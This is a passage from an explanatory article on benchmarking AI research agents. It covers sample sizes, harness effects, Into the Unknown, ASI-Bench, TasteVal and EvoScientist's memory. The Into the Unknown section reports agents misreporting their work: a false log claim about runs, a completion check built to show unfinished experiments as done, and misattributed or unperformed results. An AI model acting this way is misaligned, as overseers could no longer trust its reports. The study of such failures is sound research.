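where *n*₀₁ and *n*₁₀ are the numbers of tasks that only one of the agents solves. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The two cases give 4.2 and 1.1. (With as few as six disagreements the formula is only approximate, and counting coin tosses is safer.) When each agent has several runs per task, researchers can average its runs on each task and then compare those averages.

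All of this requires results for each task. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Opus 5.5. Their scores differ by 4.8 points, which is about one standard error of the difference if we accept the leaderboard's margins and ignore the pairing.

### How many trials a ten-point gain needs

Developers often want to know whether a change to an agent helped. Suppose that the change really raises the success rate from 34% to 44%. The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting such a difference. For 80% power and a significance threshold of 5%, the number of independent trials on each side is approximately

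$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.34 \times 0.66 + 0.44 \times 0.56)}{(0.44-0.34)^2} \approx 370.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. Because the squared difference is in the denominator, detecting a gain of five points takes roughly four times as many trials as detecting a gain of ten.

With an ICC of 0.6, three runs on each of 70 tasks provide about as much information as 95 independent trials, well short of 370. Without pairing, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a 34% success rate only if the rise is at least about 20 points.

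Pairing helps a lot if the two versions get the same result on most tasks. If they differ on only 20% of tasks (only the new version succeeds on 15%, and only the old one on 5%), about 155 tasks with one run per version are enough to detect the improvement. That is still more than twice as many tasks as Terminal-Bench-Science has. A study with a few dozen tasks can detect a very large effect but will miss most modest improvements, so finding no significant gain in such a study is poor evidence that there was none.

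### Scores belong to a model and a harness together

Differences in setup can make even a precise comparison between models misleading. On the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, Anthropic's models run in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and Grok models in Grok Build, while Google's Gemini models run in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. No model appears in more than one harness, so the leaderboard can't show how much of a gap between models in different harnesses comes from the models themselves. Effort settings also differ, with "max" for most models and "high" for Gemini. More runs would not correct for these differences, because they affect every run in the same direction.

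The sister benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 has results for two models in two harnesses each. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. The order of the models depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead when each model uses its own company's harness, and Fable 5 is ahead when both use Terminus 2, but neither lead is larger than the margins of error.

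The harness had a much larger effect in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of the software problems in a minimal harness that the researchers wrote and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The two models therefore appear about equally good in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 appears twice as good in the minimal harness. Testing every model in the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one of them may have been trained in it, as DeepSWE-preview was in R2E-Gym.

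Scores for the same model can differ between laboratories too. Buntz reports that Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 at 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. The public leaderboard lists it at 40.0%. The two sources nearly agree on the older models, with 29.0% and 30.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% and 21.4% for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that its setup reproduces those older results within noise.

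The 12.6-point gap for Fable 5.1 is too large to attribute confidently to chance, especially as the tasks were the same. The model's safeguards, which pass some biology requests to Opus 5, probably explain little of the gap, because Fable 5.1 did about as well in the life sciences (38.6%) as overall on the public leaderboard. The harness or its settings may have differed, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

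Scores sometimes differ only because of a counting rule. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 compares the company's own results on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and web tasks, with the public leaderboard. Anthropic's scores for two older models were about three points higher because the leaderboard had counted a few runs as failures when the harness crashed or otherwise produced no record of any work (11 out of 324 for Opus 4.8). Whether to include such runs depends on whether the score is meant to describe the model or the whole system.

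### Standard tools and reported costs

Giving every agent the same tools can reduce these differences. The Allen Institute for AI's *AstaBench* (2025) contains more than 2,400 problems in literature research, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Agents can use a standard search tool for scientific papers that hides everything published after a set date. Without this tool, an agent with a better database could look like a better reasoner, and correct answers could change as new papers appear. The leaderboard marks agents that use other tools, because their scores may not be comparable.

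Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2026) name cost as another confounding variable in *AstaBench*. An agent can often raise its score by solving each problem many times and taking a vote, but the higher score is little evidence of a better design. AstaBench therefore records how much text each agent's models process and converts this into dollars at uniform prices. It then shows which agents are not beaten on both score and cost by any other agent.

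The first results, from August 2025, are now dated, but they show why the same model can do well in one agent and badly in another. A simple general-purpose agent scored about three points higher with GPT-5 than with the next best models, but three of Ai2's specialised science agents did worse with GPT-5 than with older models. A lower price per token also didn't guarantee a lower total cost. Gemini Flash's price per token was six to ten times lower than that of OpenAI's o3, but in the same simple agent it cost four times as much per problem and scored half as much, because it often took more steps or got stuck in loops.

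Cost also matters when comparing models on Terminal-Bench-Science. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same success rate at launch, but the evaluation of Fable 5 cost more than three times as much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed only 15.7% of its runs, but its evaluation cost $386 in total, and its cost per successful run was about a third of GPT-6 Astra's. This comparison makes the cheaper model look better than it is if its successes were mostly on the easier tasks, and a low price per attempt doesn't help with a task that the model can't solve.

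## Into the Unknown: research questions with no known answer

Most of the benchmarks described so far grade an agent against existing human work, such as a published result or a tested program. Open research questions have no known answer to compare against. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents then wrote 15 follow-up papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check on whether the paper accurately described the work behind it.

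### Conditions in place of an answer

Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, contributed 15 problems from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each proposed a follow-up that could be done entirely in code and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. About half of the problems have a goal other than developing a better method, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

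Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' conditions into a task description and a rubric (a list of grading criteria). The scientists then reviewed both line by line and made 112 edits. Some edits corrected plain mistakes, such as a requirement in one draft to count logic gates that the prescribed software does not use.

The integrity criteria cover whether the paper matches the code and logs, the completeness criteria cover the required files and sections, and the sufficiency criteria cover the scientific goals. A submission succeeds only if it gets the top rating on every criterion. The agent can read all the conditions before it starts.

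The agent also gets the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and either a 32-processor machine or eight graphics processors. There is no time limit. When the agent stops, the researchers restart it in the same workspace and ask whether the work is complete, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra then grades the paper, code and logs four times, and a criterion counts as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agree.

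### One problem: where to measure next

A 2019 paper by Marcus Noack and colleagues describes how a program can choose the measurements in an X-ray scattering experiment. The program fits a statistical model to the data collected so far, and a rule uses the model's estimates and uncertainties to pick the next point. The follow-up is to find a rule that reconstructs test functions from fewer measurements than two existing rules, SMART and gSMART.

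The first draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. In the edited version, the strongest outcome requires a substantial speed-up on at least four of them. On each of these, the new rule must match the final error of both older rules with no more than half the measurements. Its error must also be at least one standard deviation below theirs for most of the tested budgets. The agent must report three measures of accuracy and uncertainty for every method and choose its settings by one procedure for all five functions, without tuning them by hand for each.

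To assess integrity, the grader checks that the paper's description of this procedure matches the logs and that any hand-tuned variant is labelled as such. The agent must also disclose and justify any components of the supplied software that it replaces.

Claude Opus 4.8 designed a new rule and tested it ten times with different random seeds. It ran one of the comparison methods, a regular grid, only once per function, which was sensible because a grid gives the same result every time. But it then wrote in its log that every main method had ten runs. On a three-dimensional test function, the agent's own script labelled the new rule's result a regression. The agent called this "an honest non-win" and kept the rule. It acknowledged that it had not reached the required speed-up on even two functions, and submitted a paper reporting a modest advance.

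Lee and colleagues found no sign that the agent had invented any runs. They classed its false statement about the grid as lenient self-checking, and its decision to submit despite the shortfall as insufficient backtracking. In a manual review of 64 runs, they found lenient self-checking in 58 and insufficient backtracking in 34. In another run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed all 41 runs as finished.

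### What the integrity failures consist of

The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. Many submissions had several faults.

Agents typically misreported their experiments rather than inventing results outright. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the judge's verdicts and found, for example, a paper that claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. They also traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper, for example, reported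 a baseline's result as that of the new method. The other six were not in the files, though an agent may have computed them without saving them. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported results were misattributed.

Misattributed numbers mislead readers as much as invented ones do. They are easier to prevent, for instance by having a program copy results from the files into the paper, but harder to detect. About nine in ten of the unsupported claims would have passed a simple search for the reported number in the agent's files.

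The number of failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, and it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the figure of 114 is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may also be biased, because it is one of the nine models being tested and has the best scores. But Opus 5.5 also found the fewest integrity faults in submissions from OpenAI's models, so their advantage on integrity is probably not just due to bias in the judge.

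### Partial scores

Each agent wrote 15 papers. The "direction" criteria in the table combine completeness and sufficiency.

| Backbone model | Integrity criteria met | Direction criteria met | Papers with full integrity | Papers meeting at least 90% of sufficiency criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
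| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, fully passed both integrity and completeness, but it fell short on the scientific conditions. The most common problem was inadequate files or records, which affected 128 submissions, while 83 missed the scientific targets. Agents missed many conditions that required care more than insight.

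### What zero out of 135 shows

If every submission had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of 135 failures would be (1 − *p*)¹³⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/135} \approx 0.022.$$

This suggests a success rate of at most about 2%. But the submissions share 15 problems, and if one agent fails a problem, the others probably will too. In the extreme case where all nine agents succeed or fail on the same problems, there are only 15 independent results, and the bound rises to 18%. The bound is also 18% for any single agent, because each made only 15 attempts. An agent that could solve one such problem in ten would still solve none of the 15 about a fifth of the time.

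Nobody knows whether all the conditions can be met, because the problems have no reference solution. For example, there may be no measurement rule that halves the budget on four of the five functions. No scientist has attempted the problems under the same rules, so the result does not show that agents do worse than people. Even if the science is very difficult, that does not excuse false claims or missing logs, since an agent can report a failed experiment accurately.

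The pass rule is also very strict. In one chemistry problem, a fivefold reduction in a certain calculation earns full credit and a threefold reduction earns only partial credit, so a paper that achieved the threefold reduction would fail. Totals from Alfaqeeh and colleagues imply about 79 criteria per submission, nearly three times as many as in EXP-Bench. With that many criteria, a judge that wrongly marked 1% of met criteria as unmet would fail more than half of all perfect papers.

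Occasional grading errors can't explain the whole result, though, because even GPT-6 Astra missed about ten direction criteria per paper. Lee and colleagues also asked the original authors to assess papers by three of the agents. The automated judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their points about whether the papers had met the goal. This is good evidence that the judge detects real faults, but weaker evidence that it doesn't report false ones, because the comparison started from the original authors' criticisms.

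### Testing an evolution mechanism at the floor

A developer might add a memory to one of these agents and run both versions on all 15 problems. If both scored zero, the floor effect could be hiding a benefit from the memory. For a task-by-task comparison to show a significant improvement, the new version would have to solve at least six problems that the old one failed. A rise in the success rate from zero to 10% would almost certainly go undetected.

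The share of criteria met is more informative. If the agent learned from its memory to save a log of every run, its completeness score would rise even if no paper passed. A higher score need not mean better science, so the developer should report the scientific conditions separately. The 15 problems contain more than a thousand criteria, but those for a single paper are not independent, just as repeated runs of one task are not. The uncertainty therefore still depends mostly on the number of problems. Both versions would also need the same number of restarts.

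### ASI-Bench: taking away the instructions

The agents in Into the Unknown knew the goal but had to work out most of the method. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much this freedom lowers agents' performance. The benchmark has 60 research projects in 11 fields, each in four versions with the same data, required outputs and scoring rules.

In one project, which has four versions, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. The first version supplies the governing equation, its numerical form and the procedure for solving it. The second gives only the type of equation and suitable numerical approaches. The third gives only the observations, the goal and the required outputs, and the fourth adds irrelevant information to the third.

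| Guidance | Average of 18 agents | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal and data with distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

These are average scores out of 100, not success rates. Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average score by almost 22 points, and removing the method as well lowered it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method.

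The data support this only in part. In the example above, the full instructions give the equation, so removing them also takes away scientific information that the agent then has to discover. And if an agent can't carry out a method, telling it which one to use won't help much, even if it would have chosen badly on its own. The small second drop therefore doesn't show that agents choose methods as well as experts do.

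Two benchmarks with the same scientific goals can give very different scores because of what the instructions reveal. Help during the run raises the same problem. In *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), agents start from the third version of an ASI-Bench project and can get advice on the method from a simulated researcher, so their scores are not comparable with those of agents working alone.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments better than experts

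*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. It tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results in eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the score. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

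The researchers recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

The main measure compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The comparison favors the experts, because the model's result is an average over repeated runs and the human baseline is the best attempt.

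The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It rests on seven tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused the eighth. It is also partly indirect, since Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then convert the result into human units. They keep the tasks secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the tasks represent AI research.

### Why the results do not conflict

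Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline in TasteVal and produced no successful paper in Into the Unknown. The two benchmarks asked it for different things:

| | Into the Unknown | ASI-Bench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | carry out a study and write the paper | carry out a project and deliver the results | choose and interpret experiments |
| Grading | rubric for paper, code and logs | task-specific scoring against known results | numerical score on a hidden test set |
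| Standard for the headline result | every condition fully met | average score out of 100 | computing time compared with an expert's |

In TasteVal's format, a coding agent would run each measurement rule proposed for the X-ray problem, and a script would calculate its error. A model could do well by finding a good rule sooner than an expert, even if the rule was slightly worse than gSMART on one function. The model would not write a paper, so it could not attribute a number to the wrong experiment. It also would not have to meet a target that no human has reached.

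TasteVal's tasks also provide quick, reliable feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this may overstate progress on research in general. In Into the Unknown, the agent has to decide whether its work is good enough, and agents often stopped early. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 1.3 hours and Opus 5.5's 5.3 hours, although neither had a time limit. In a separate test described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A model may be good at choosing the next experiment when it has a score to guide it, but poor at recognising that an unfinished study needs another one.

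## EvoScientist: a before-and-after test by the system's authors

Agents might repeat fewer mistakes if they could remember earlier projects. EvoScientist, a system that proposes and runs computational research in AI, evolves by keeping notes on which ideas and code worked. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoScientist* that the system's code ran successfully more often after this evolution than before. They also report that a language model judge preferred the full system's research ideas to those from a version without idea evolution.

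Both results favour the memory. But it is unclear whether the system learned anything it could apply to a new problem, mainly because the researchers do not state where the tested memories came from.

### Three agents and two memories

A user starts with a broad request, such as one for a research proposal on speech recognition for languages with little data. The researcher agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the literature and drafts up to 21 ideas, criticising and refining them as it goes. It then ranks them in a tournament with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players by their wins and losses. The winning idea becomes a full proposal.

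The engineer agent, which runs on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, turns the proposal into experiments in four stages. It has up to 20 attempts at an initial implementation, 12 at tuning its settings, 12 at implementing the proposed method and 18 at running ablations. When a program fails, the agent reads the error log and revises the code.

An evolution manager agent then writes two memories. The ideation memory contains research directions that failed and promising ones, which the manager extracts from the three top-ranked ideas. The experimentation memory contains strategies for processing data and training models. On a later project, the researcher agent receives the two most relevant notes from the ideation memory, and the engineer agent receives one from the experimentation memory. The backbone models' weights stay the same.

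The software the team released in March 2026 has a different structure from the system in the paper. EvoScientist's package page describes six sub-agents, including a planner and a debugger, and a memory that grows with every turn of a conversation. Other groups have since tested EvoScientist, but results for the released package may not apply to the system in the paper.

### From a failed experiment to a later prompt

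Lyu and colleagues publish the manager's prompts, so readers can follow a lesson through the system. For example, the engineer agent might test a new way of generating artificial training sentences for machine translation and find that the resulting model translates worse than the baseline.

The manager receives the proposal and a report with the logs and measurements. The proposal counts as failed if the engineer couldn't get any code to run within the permitted attempts, or if the code ran but the new method did worse than the baseline. The manager must then name the likely cause, cite evidence from the report and suggest three to six countermeasures. In this example, it might conclude that there were too many artificial sentences relative to the few real ones, and recommend limiting the share of artificial sentences.

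The manager condenses all this into a short note with a title, a summary, the conditions in which the warning applies, and search tags. When a user later asks for a proposal on reducing bias in machine translation, the system converts the request and the stored notes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It adds the two notes whose embeddings are closest to the request to the researcher agent's prompt. The agent can then avoid the same mistake, but it can also ignore the advice.

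The rule for failures can also mark a good idea as failed because the engineer agent was not skilled enough to implement it. The manager's note should mention the cause, but the idea still enters the memory as an unsuccessful direction. EvoScientist's *Evo-Memory* (2026) describes the team's later memory tool, which separates implementation bugs from fundamental dead ends.

Notes in the experimentation memory are more like recipes. The manager is prompted to summarise the winning implementation in enough detail for another engineer to rebuild it, including the software libraries, preprocessing steps and settings such as the learning rate. Such a note could help a lot on the same project but much less on a different one.

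### What the code test measured

Lyu and colleagues measured the execution success rate before and after the experimentation memory evolved, using proposals for 30 research queries about AI. The last row of the table follows from the other two if the overall figure is a simple average of the four stages.

| Stage | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 34.39% | 44.56% | 10.17 |
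| Proposed method | 20.33% | 21.57% | 1.24 |
| Average of the other three | 39.1% | 52.2% | 13.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from stages other than the one that implements the new idea. This is to be expected, because the memory can't contain a working version of a method that nobody has tried. Old code for loading data or training a standard model is often reusable, and the initial stage reproduces a baseline, according to the project's instructions as listed in skills.sh's *research ideation*. Lyu and colleagues call the improvement in the stage that implements the new idea modest and suggest that richer histories and more detailed feedback might help.

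A trial counts as successful if the code runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and produces valid outputs, even if the hypothesis is unsound or the new method does not work. A program that shows the method to be worse than the baseline therefore raises the execution success rate, even though the manager records the proposal as a failure. As in EXP-Bench, code that runs may not implement the proposal correctly, so the rate would also rise if the memory led the agent to write simpler programs that left out difficult parts.

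A higher success rate still saves time and computing costs, but it may have only a small effect on how many projects end up with working code, because the agent can try again. If each attempt at the proposed method succeeded independently 20.33% of the time, the agent would get working code within 12 attempts in 93% of projects, compared with 95% at a success rate of 21.57%.

### Why attempts on the same query are not independent

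Real attempts on one query share a proposal, a dataset and a software environment. If the proposal needs data that the agent can't download, all 12 attempts may fail. If one attempt works, later ones can build on its code and will probably work too.

The published rates appear to count several attempts per query, because one pass or fail for each of 30 queries could give a rate of 20.00% or 23.33%, but not 20.33%. If the agent used all its attempts, the proposed-method stage would have 360, and the gain there would amount to four or five more working programs.

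The uncertainty in the ten-point overall gain depends heavily on how closely the attempts are related. With all 62 attempts on each query, each condition would have 1,860 attempts. If they were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, and chance could hardly explain the gain. If all attempts on a query succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 12.5 points, and the gain could easily be chance. (Both calculations treat the two conditions as separate samples.)

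The true value lies in between. Lyu and colleagues do not report a margin of error for the code test or how many times they repeated it. Results for each query would allow a proper estimate.

### What else may have changed

Lyu and colleagues state that they used consistent task settings for EvoScientist and its rivals. But they do not specify in the main text or appendices which projects filled the memory, or whether the agent had the same resources in the before and after tests.

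Where the memory came from matters most. The appendices list only one set of 30 queries. If the system built its memory from those queries and then worked on them again, the engineer agent probably received a recipe from its own earlier work on the same topic. A ten-point gain would then be unsurprising, and it would be evidence of within-task evolution, not the improvement across tasks that the researchers want.

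If the memory came from other projects, the gain would be better evidence of transferable lessons, provided the projects were sufficiently different. Two of the 30 queries concern machine translation and three concern language models that write code, so a random split could put similar queries on both sides.

Resources are also a problem, because filling the memory takes a round of earlier experiments, with up to 62 attempts per project, and extra model calls to write the notes. If that round used the test queries, a fair control would give an agent without the memory the same number of extra attempts and model calls on them. Extra attempts can raise the average success rate in a search like EvoScientist's, where the agent learns from errors and can build on code that already runs, though they wouldn't if each attempt were independent.

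The proposals may also have differed between the two measurements. The researcher agent writes the proposals that the engineer agent carries out, and its own memory is meant to make them more feasible. If it wrote new proposals for the second measurement, some of the gain could come from easier proposals. Using the same proposals both times would rule this out, but Lyu and colleagues do not say whether they did.

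The test shows that the whole loop runs, from a finished experiment to a stored strategy to a later prompt. The execution rate was also higher in the later condition, but the test can't show whether the increase came from general lessons or from saved solutions, additional work or easier proposals.

### Judging ideas in pairs

In an ablation of the ideation memory, Lyu and colleagues removed the evolution of promising directions, the evolution of failed directions, or both, and compared the resulting ideas with the full system's on all 30 queries. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of queries.

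| Version without | Novelty: lost, tied, won | Feasibility: lost, tied, won |
|---|---|---|
| Promising directions | 20, 5, 5 | 15, 9, 6 |
| Failed directions | 13, 8, 9 | 19, 8, 3 |
| Both | 24, 3, 3 | 25, 4, 1 |

Without any idea evolution, the system lost 80% of the comparisons on novelty (24 losses to 3 wins, excluding ties) and 83% on feasibility. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 3 would occur only about once in 20,000 tests. The differences in relevance and clarity were much smaller, and nearly half of those comparisons were ties.

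The researchers conclude that removing the record of failed directions especially harms feasibility, but the evidence for this is weaker. The version without that record lost on feasibility for 19 queries, compared with 15 for the version without promising directions, and a difference of four queries could easily be chance.

For each comparison, the judge sees the research goal and the two ideas. It writes a side-by-side analysis and scores each idea from 1 to 10 on clarity, novelty, feasibility and relevance. The scores on each criterion then produce a win, a tie or a loss. Because the judge only compares two answers to the same request, the scores don't need to mean the same thing across topics.

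Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so Lyu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge gives an extra point to whichever idea comes first, each idea gets that point once and the advantage cancels out.

Swapping the ideas' positions does not remove the judge's preferences for longer, more detailed or more technical text, because those qualities move with the idea. The criteria may also favour the full system because of its memory. The manager is prompted to explain why each direction is promising in terms of novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, the judge's four criteria, and to give a short validation plan. The full system therefore gets notes that could help it write what the judge rewards, whether or not the underlying idea is better.

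"Feasibility" also has a narrow meaning here, because the judge has to assess the rigour of the research design, "NOT which is more likely to succeed". Lyu and colleagues do not report running experiments on the ideas from the reduced versions, so the ablation can't show that remembering failures led to more successful experiments.

EvoScientist's authors checked the model they used as a judge against three experts with doctorates, using 120 pairs in which EvoScientist competed with four rival systems. The model and the experts agreed on novelty in 88% of the pairs and on feasibility in 83%. Much of the agreement on novelty could be expected by chance, because both usually preferred EvoScientist. The experts did so in 82.5% of the pairs and the model in 78%. Two judges who voted at random with those frequencies would agree about two-thirds of the time.

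The agreement is well above that, so the judge probably detects much of what experts notice. However, the check did not include pairs from the ablation. Those ideas come from the same model and nearly the same harness, and the differences between them may be harder to judge.

The full EvoScientist had an average lead (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) of 46 points over its version without idea evolution, but only 29 points over AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system for automated research. The remaining parts of EvoScientist may therefore be weaker than AI Scientist-v2, or removing the memory may have damaged the system in some other way. Leads against different opponents may also not be comparable. Comparing the reduced version directly with AI Scientist-v2 would help to settle this, and so would replacing the evolved notes with other text of the same length.

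### Six accepted papers

EvoScientist also produced six papers for the International Conference on AI Scientists, held in Beijing in November 2025. All six were accepted, and two won awards. The conference invited papers written wholly or partly by AI and used AI in its reviews, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago researchers help launch first International Conference on AI Scientists in Beijing*.

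The AI Scientist track accepted 26 of 82 submissions, including all six from EvoScientist. It accepted 20 of the other 76, or 26%. If six papers each had an independent 26% chance of acceptance, all six would be accepted about once in 3,000 cases. This suggests that the reviewers thought EvoScientist's papers were better than typical submissions to the track.

The acceptances do not show how much evolution contributed, because Lyu and colleagues submitted no papers from a version with an empty memory. They also chose which six ideas to develop and took the paper-writing module from AI Scientist-v2. They attribute the reviewers' praise for novelty and experiments partly to the memories, and describe how the agents retrieved notes while working on the award-winning papers. Retrieval shows that the agents used the memory, but not that they would have done worse without it. Zhang (2025) announced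 the acceptances in *Paper Accepted* on 15 November 2025, four months before the tests were published, so the system may also have changed in between.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that a paper is correct. The conference's best paper, *Adaptive Evidential Meta-Learning with Hyper-Conditioned Priors for Calibrated ECG Personalisation* (2025), proposes a way to adapt a heart-signal classifier to individual patients. An automated review of the accepted version, the third, found that a table gives the method's accuracy as 90.1% while the paper's plots show 60% or less. It also found that an ablation plot contradicts its caption, which credits one component with significantly reducing calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy). An execution success rate would not detect either problem.

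## The autoresearch harness study: changing one memory component at a time

Tam and colleagues' harness study of November 2026 changes one part of an agent's memory at a time. This avoids most of the problem with EvoScientist's before-and-after test, which could not separate the effect of the memory from anything else that may have changed. The best version condenses each past attempt into a few sentences but lets the agent reopen the full record. It scored 8.6% higher on average than a version that drops the oldest attempts.

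This is good evidence that a well-kept record helps an agent on the task it is working on. How much it helps is less certain, because the researchers report no error bars, and on one of the two benchmarks they report the best of 100 attempts, all graded on the test set.

### One attempt, step by step

The model first chooses whether to propose a new approach, refine the best solution so far or debug it. The skill picker then selects stored lessons ("skills"), the model writes a complete program, and the benchmark runs and scores it. Finally, the skill writer can record new lessons. The agent runs this loop 100 times on each machine-learning competition and 50 times on each programming problem.

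The prompt for writing the program can hold at most 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It contains the task description, any standing rules, the chosen skills and some form of the earlier attempts. Full attempts include code, reasoning and program output, so they soon exceed the limit.

The baseline version keeps full records of as many recent attempts as it can and permanently discards older ones. On average, the model has access to 6.2 recent attempts. By attempt 50, the model has no record of attempt 10 unless a skill mentions that attempt.

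Every version starts a task from the same deliberately weak program, so none can get ahead just because of a lucky first idea.

### Five changes to the memory

Two of the variants change how the agent keeps its history. In folding, the model writes a two-to-four-sentence digest of each attempt. The prompt contains these digests, and the model can "unfold" selected attempts to see their code and error messages again. In compaction, the model merges all older attempts into one running summary and keeps only the latest ones in full. It can't recover an individual attempt from the summary.

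The other three variants keep the baseline's history and change how the agent manages its skills:

- Deletion removes a skill once the model has gone five attempts in a row without picking it.
- Merging compares each new skill with the existing ones, using embeddings. If the closest match has a similarity of at least 0.8, the model combines the two.
- Promotion turns a skill into a standing rule, which then appears in every later prompt. The skill must have been in use during at least one attempt that set a new best score.

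Merging can remove the detail that made a lesson useful. In a competition on cleaning up scanned documents, one skill recorded exactly where the agent's code lacked a closing parenthesis. After three merges, it contained only general advice about balancing brackets. The same error came back at attempt 79, and the agent failed to fix it at attempt 80 even though it had retrieved the merged skill.

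Promoted rules can stay in the prompt after they stop being useful. In another competition, the agent promoted advice on refining LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. It later switched to a neural network, which produced every new best score from then on, but the LightGBM advice stayed.

Folding is one component, but it changes two things at once: it keeps a separate digest for each attempt and lets the model reopen the original. A version with digests but no way to reopen the originals would show how much each feature contributes. Folding also needs extra model calls, so the comparison matches the number of attempts and the context size but not total tokens.

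### Gold-normalised scores and speedups

The researchers used ten competitions from MLE-Bench, which have different metrics. They convert each result into a gold-normalised score (GNS):

$$\text{GNS} = 100 \times \frac{s-s_0}{s_{\text{gold}}-s_0}.$$

Here *s* is the agent's best score, *s*₀ is the score of a submission that does nothing useful, and *s*_gold is the score that would have earned a gold medal on Kaggle. In a competition to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, for example, the metric is a prediction error. Doing nothing gives an error of 0.693 and gold requires 0.114, so an agent with an error of 0.15 has a GNS of 93.7. Scores above 100 are possible. In the overall average, each of the four competitions that MLE-Bench rates as medium difficulty counts twice as much as each of the six easier ones.

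The second benchmark is KernelBench, in which agents write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. *KernelBench* (2025) defines speedup as the time taken by PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, divided by the time taken by the agent's kernel. Tam and colleagues average the speedups on 50 problems with a geometric mean, so speedups of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

The study excludes three problems whose correct output is almost always zero, because a kernel that just returns zeros would pass. It also rejects kernels that change the numerical precision settings. According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), inflated speedups come mainly from kernels whose precision doesn't match the PyTorch baseline.

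Tam and colleagues measure speedups against PyTorch's default "eager" mode, an undemanding baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* found that models often beat eager mode on some kinds of operation but rarely beat PyTorch's automatic compiler on operations limited by computing power. The speedups are therefore more useful for comparing the memories than for judging how good the kernels are.

### Folding came first in every setting

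The table shows the baseline's scores and the relative change for each variant.

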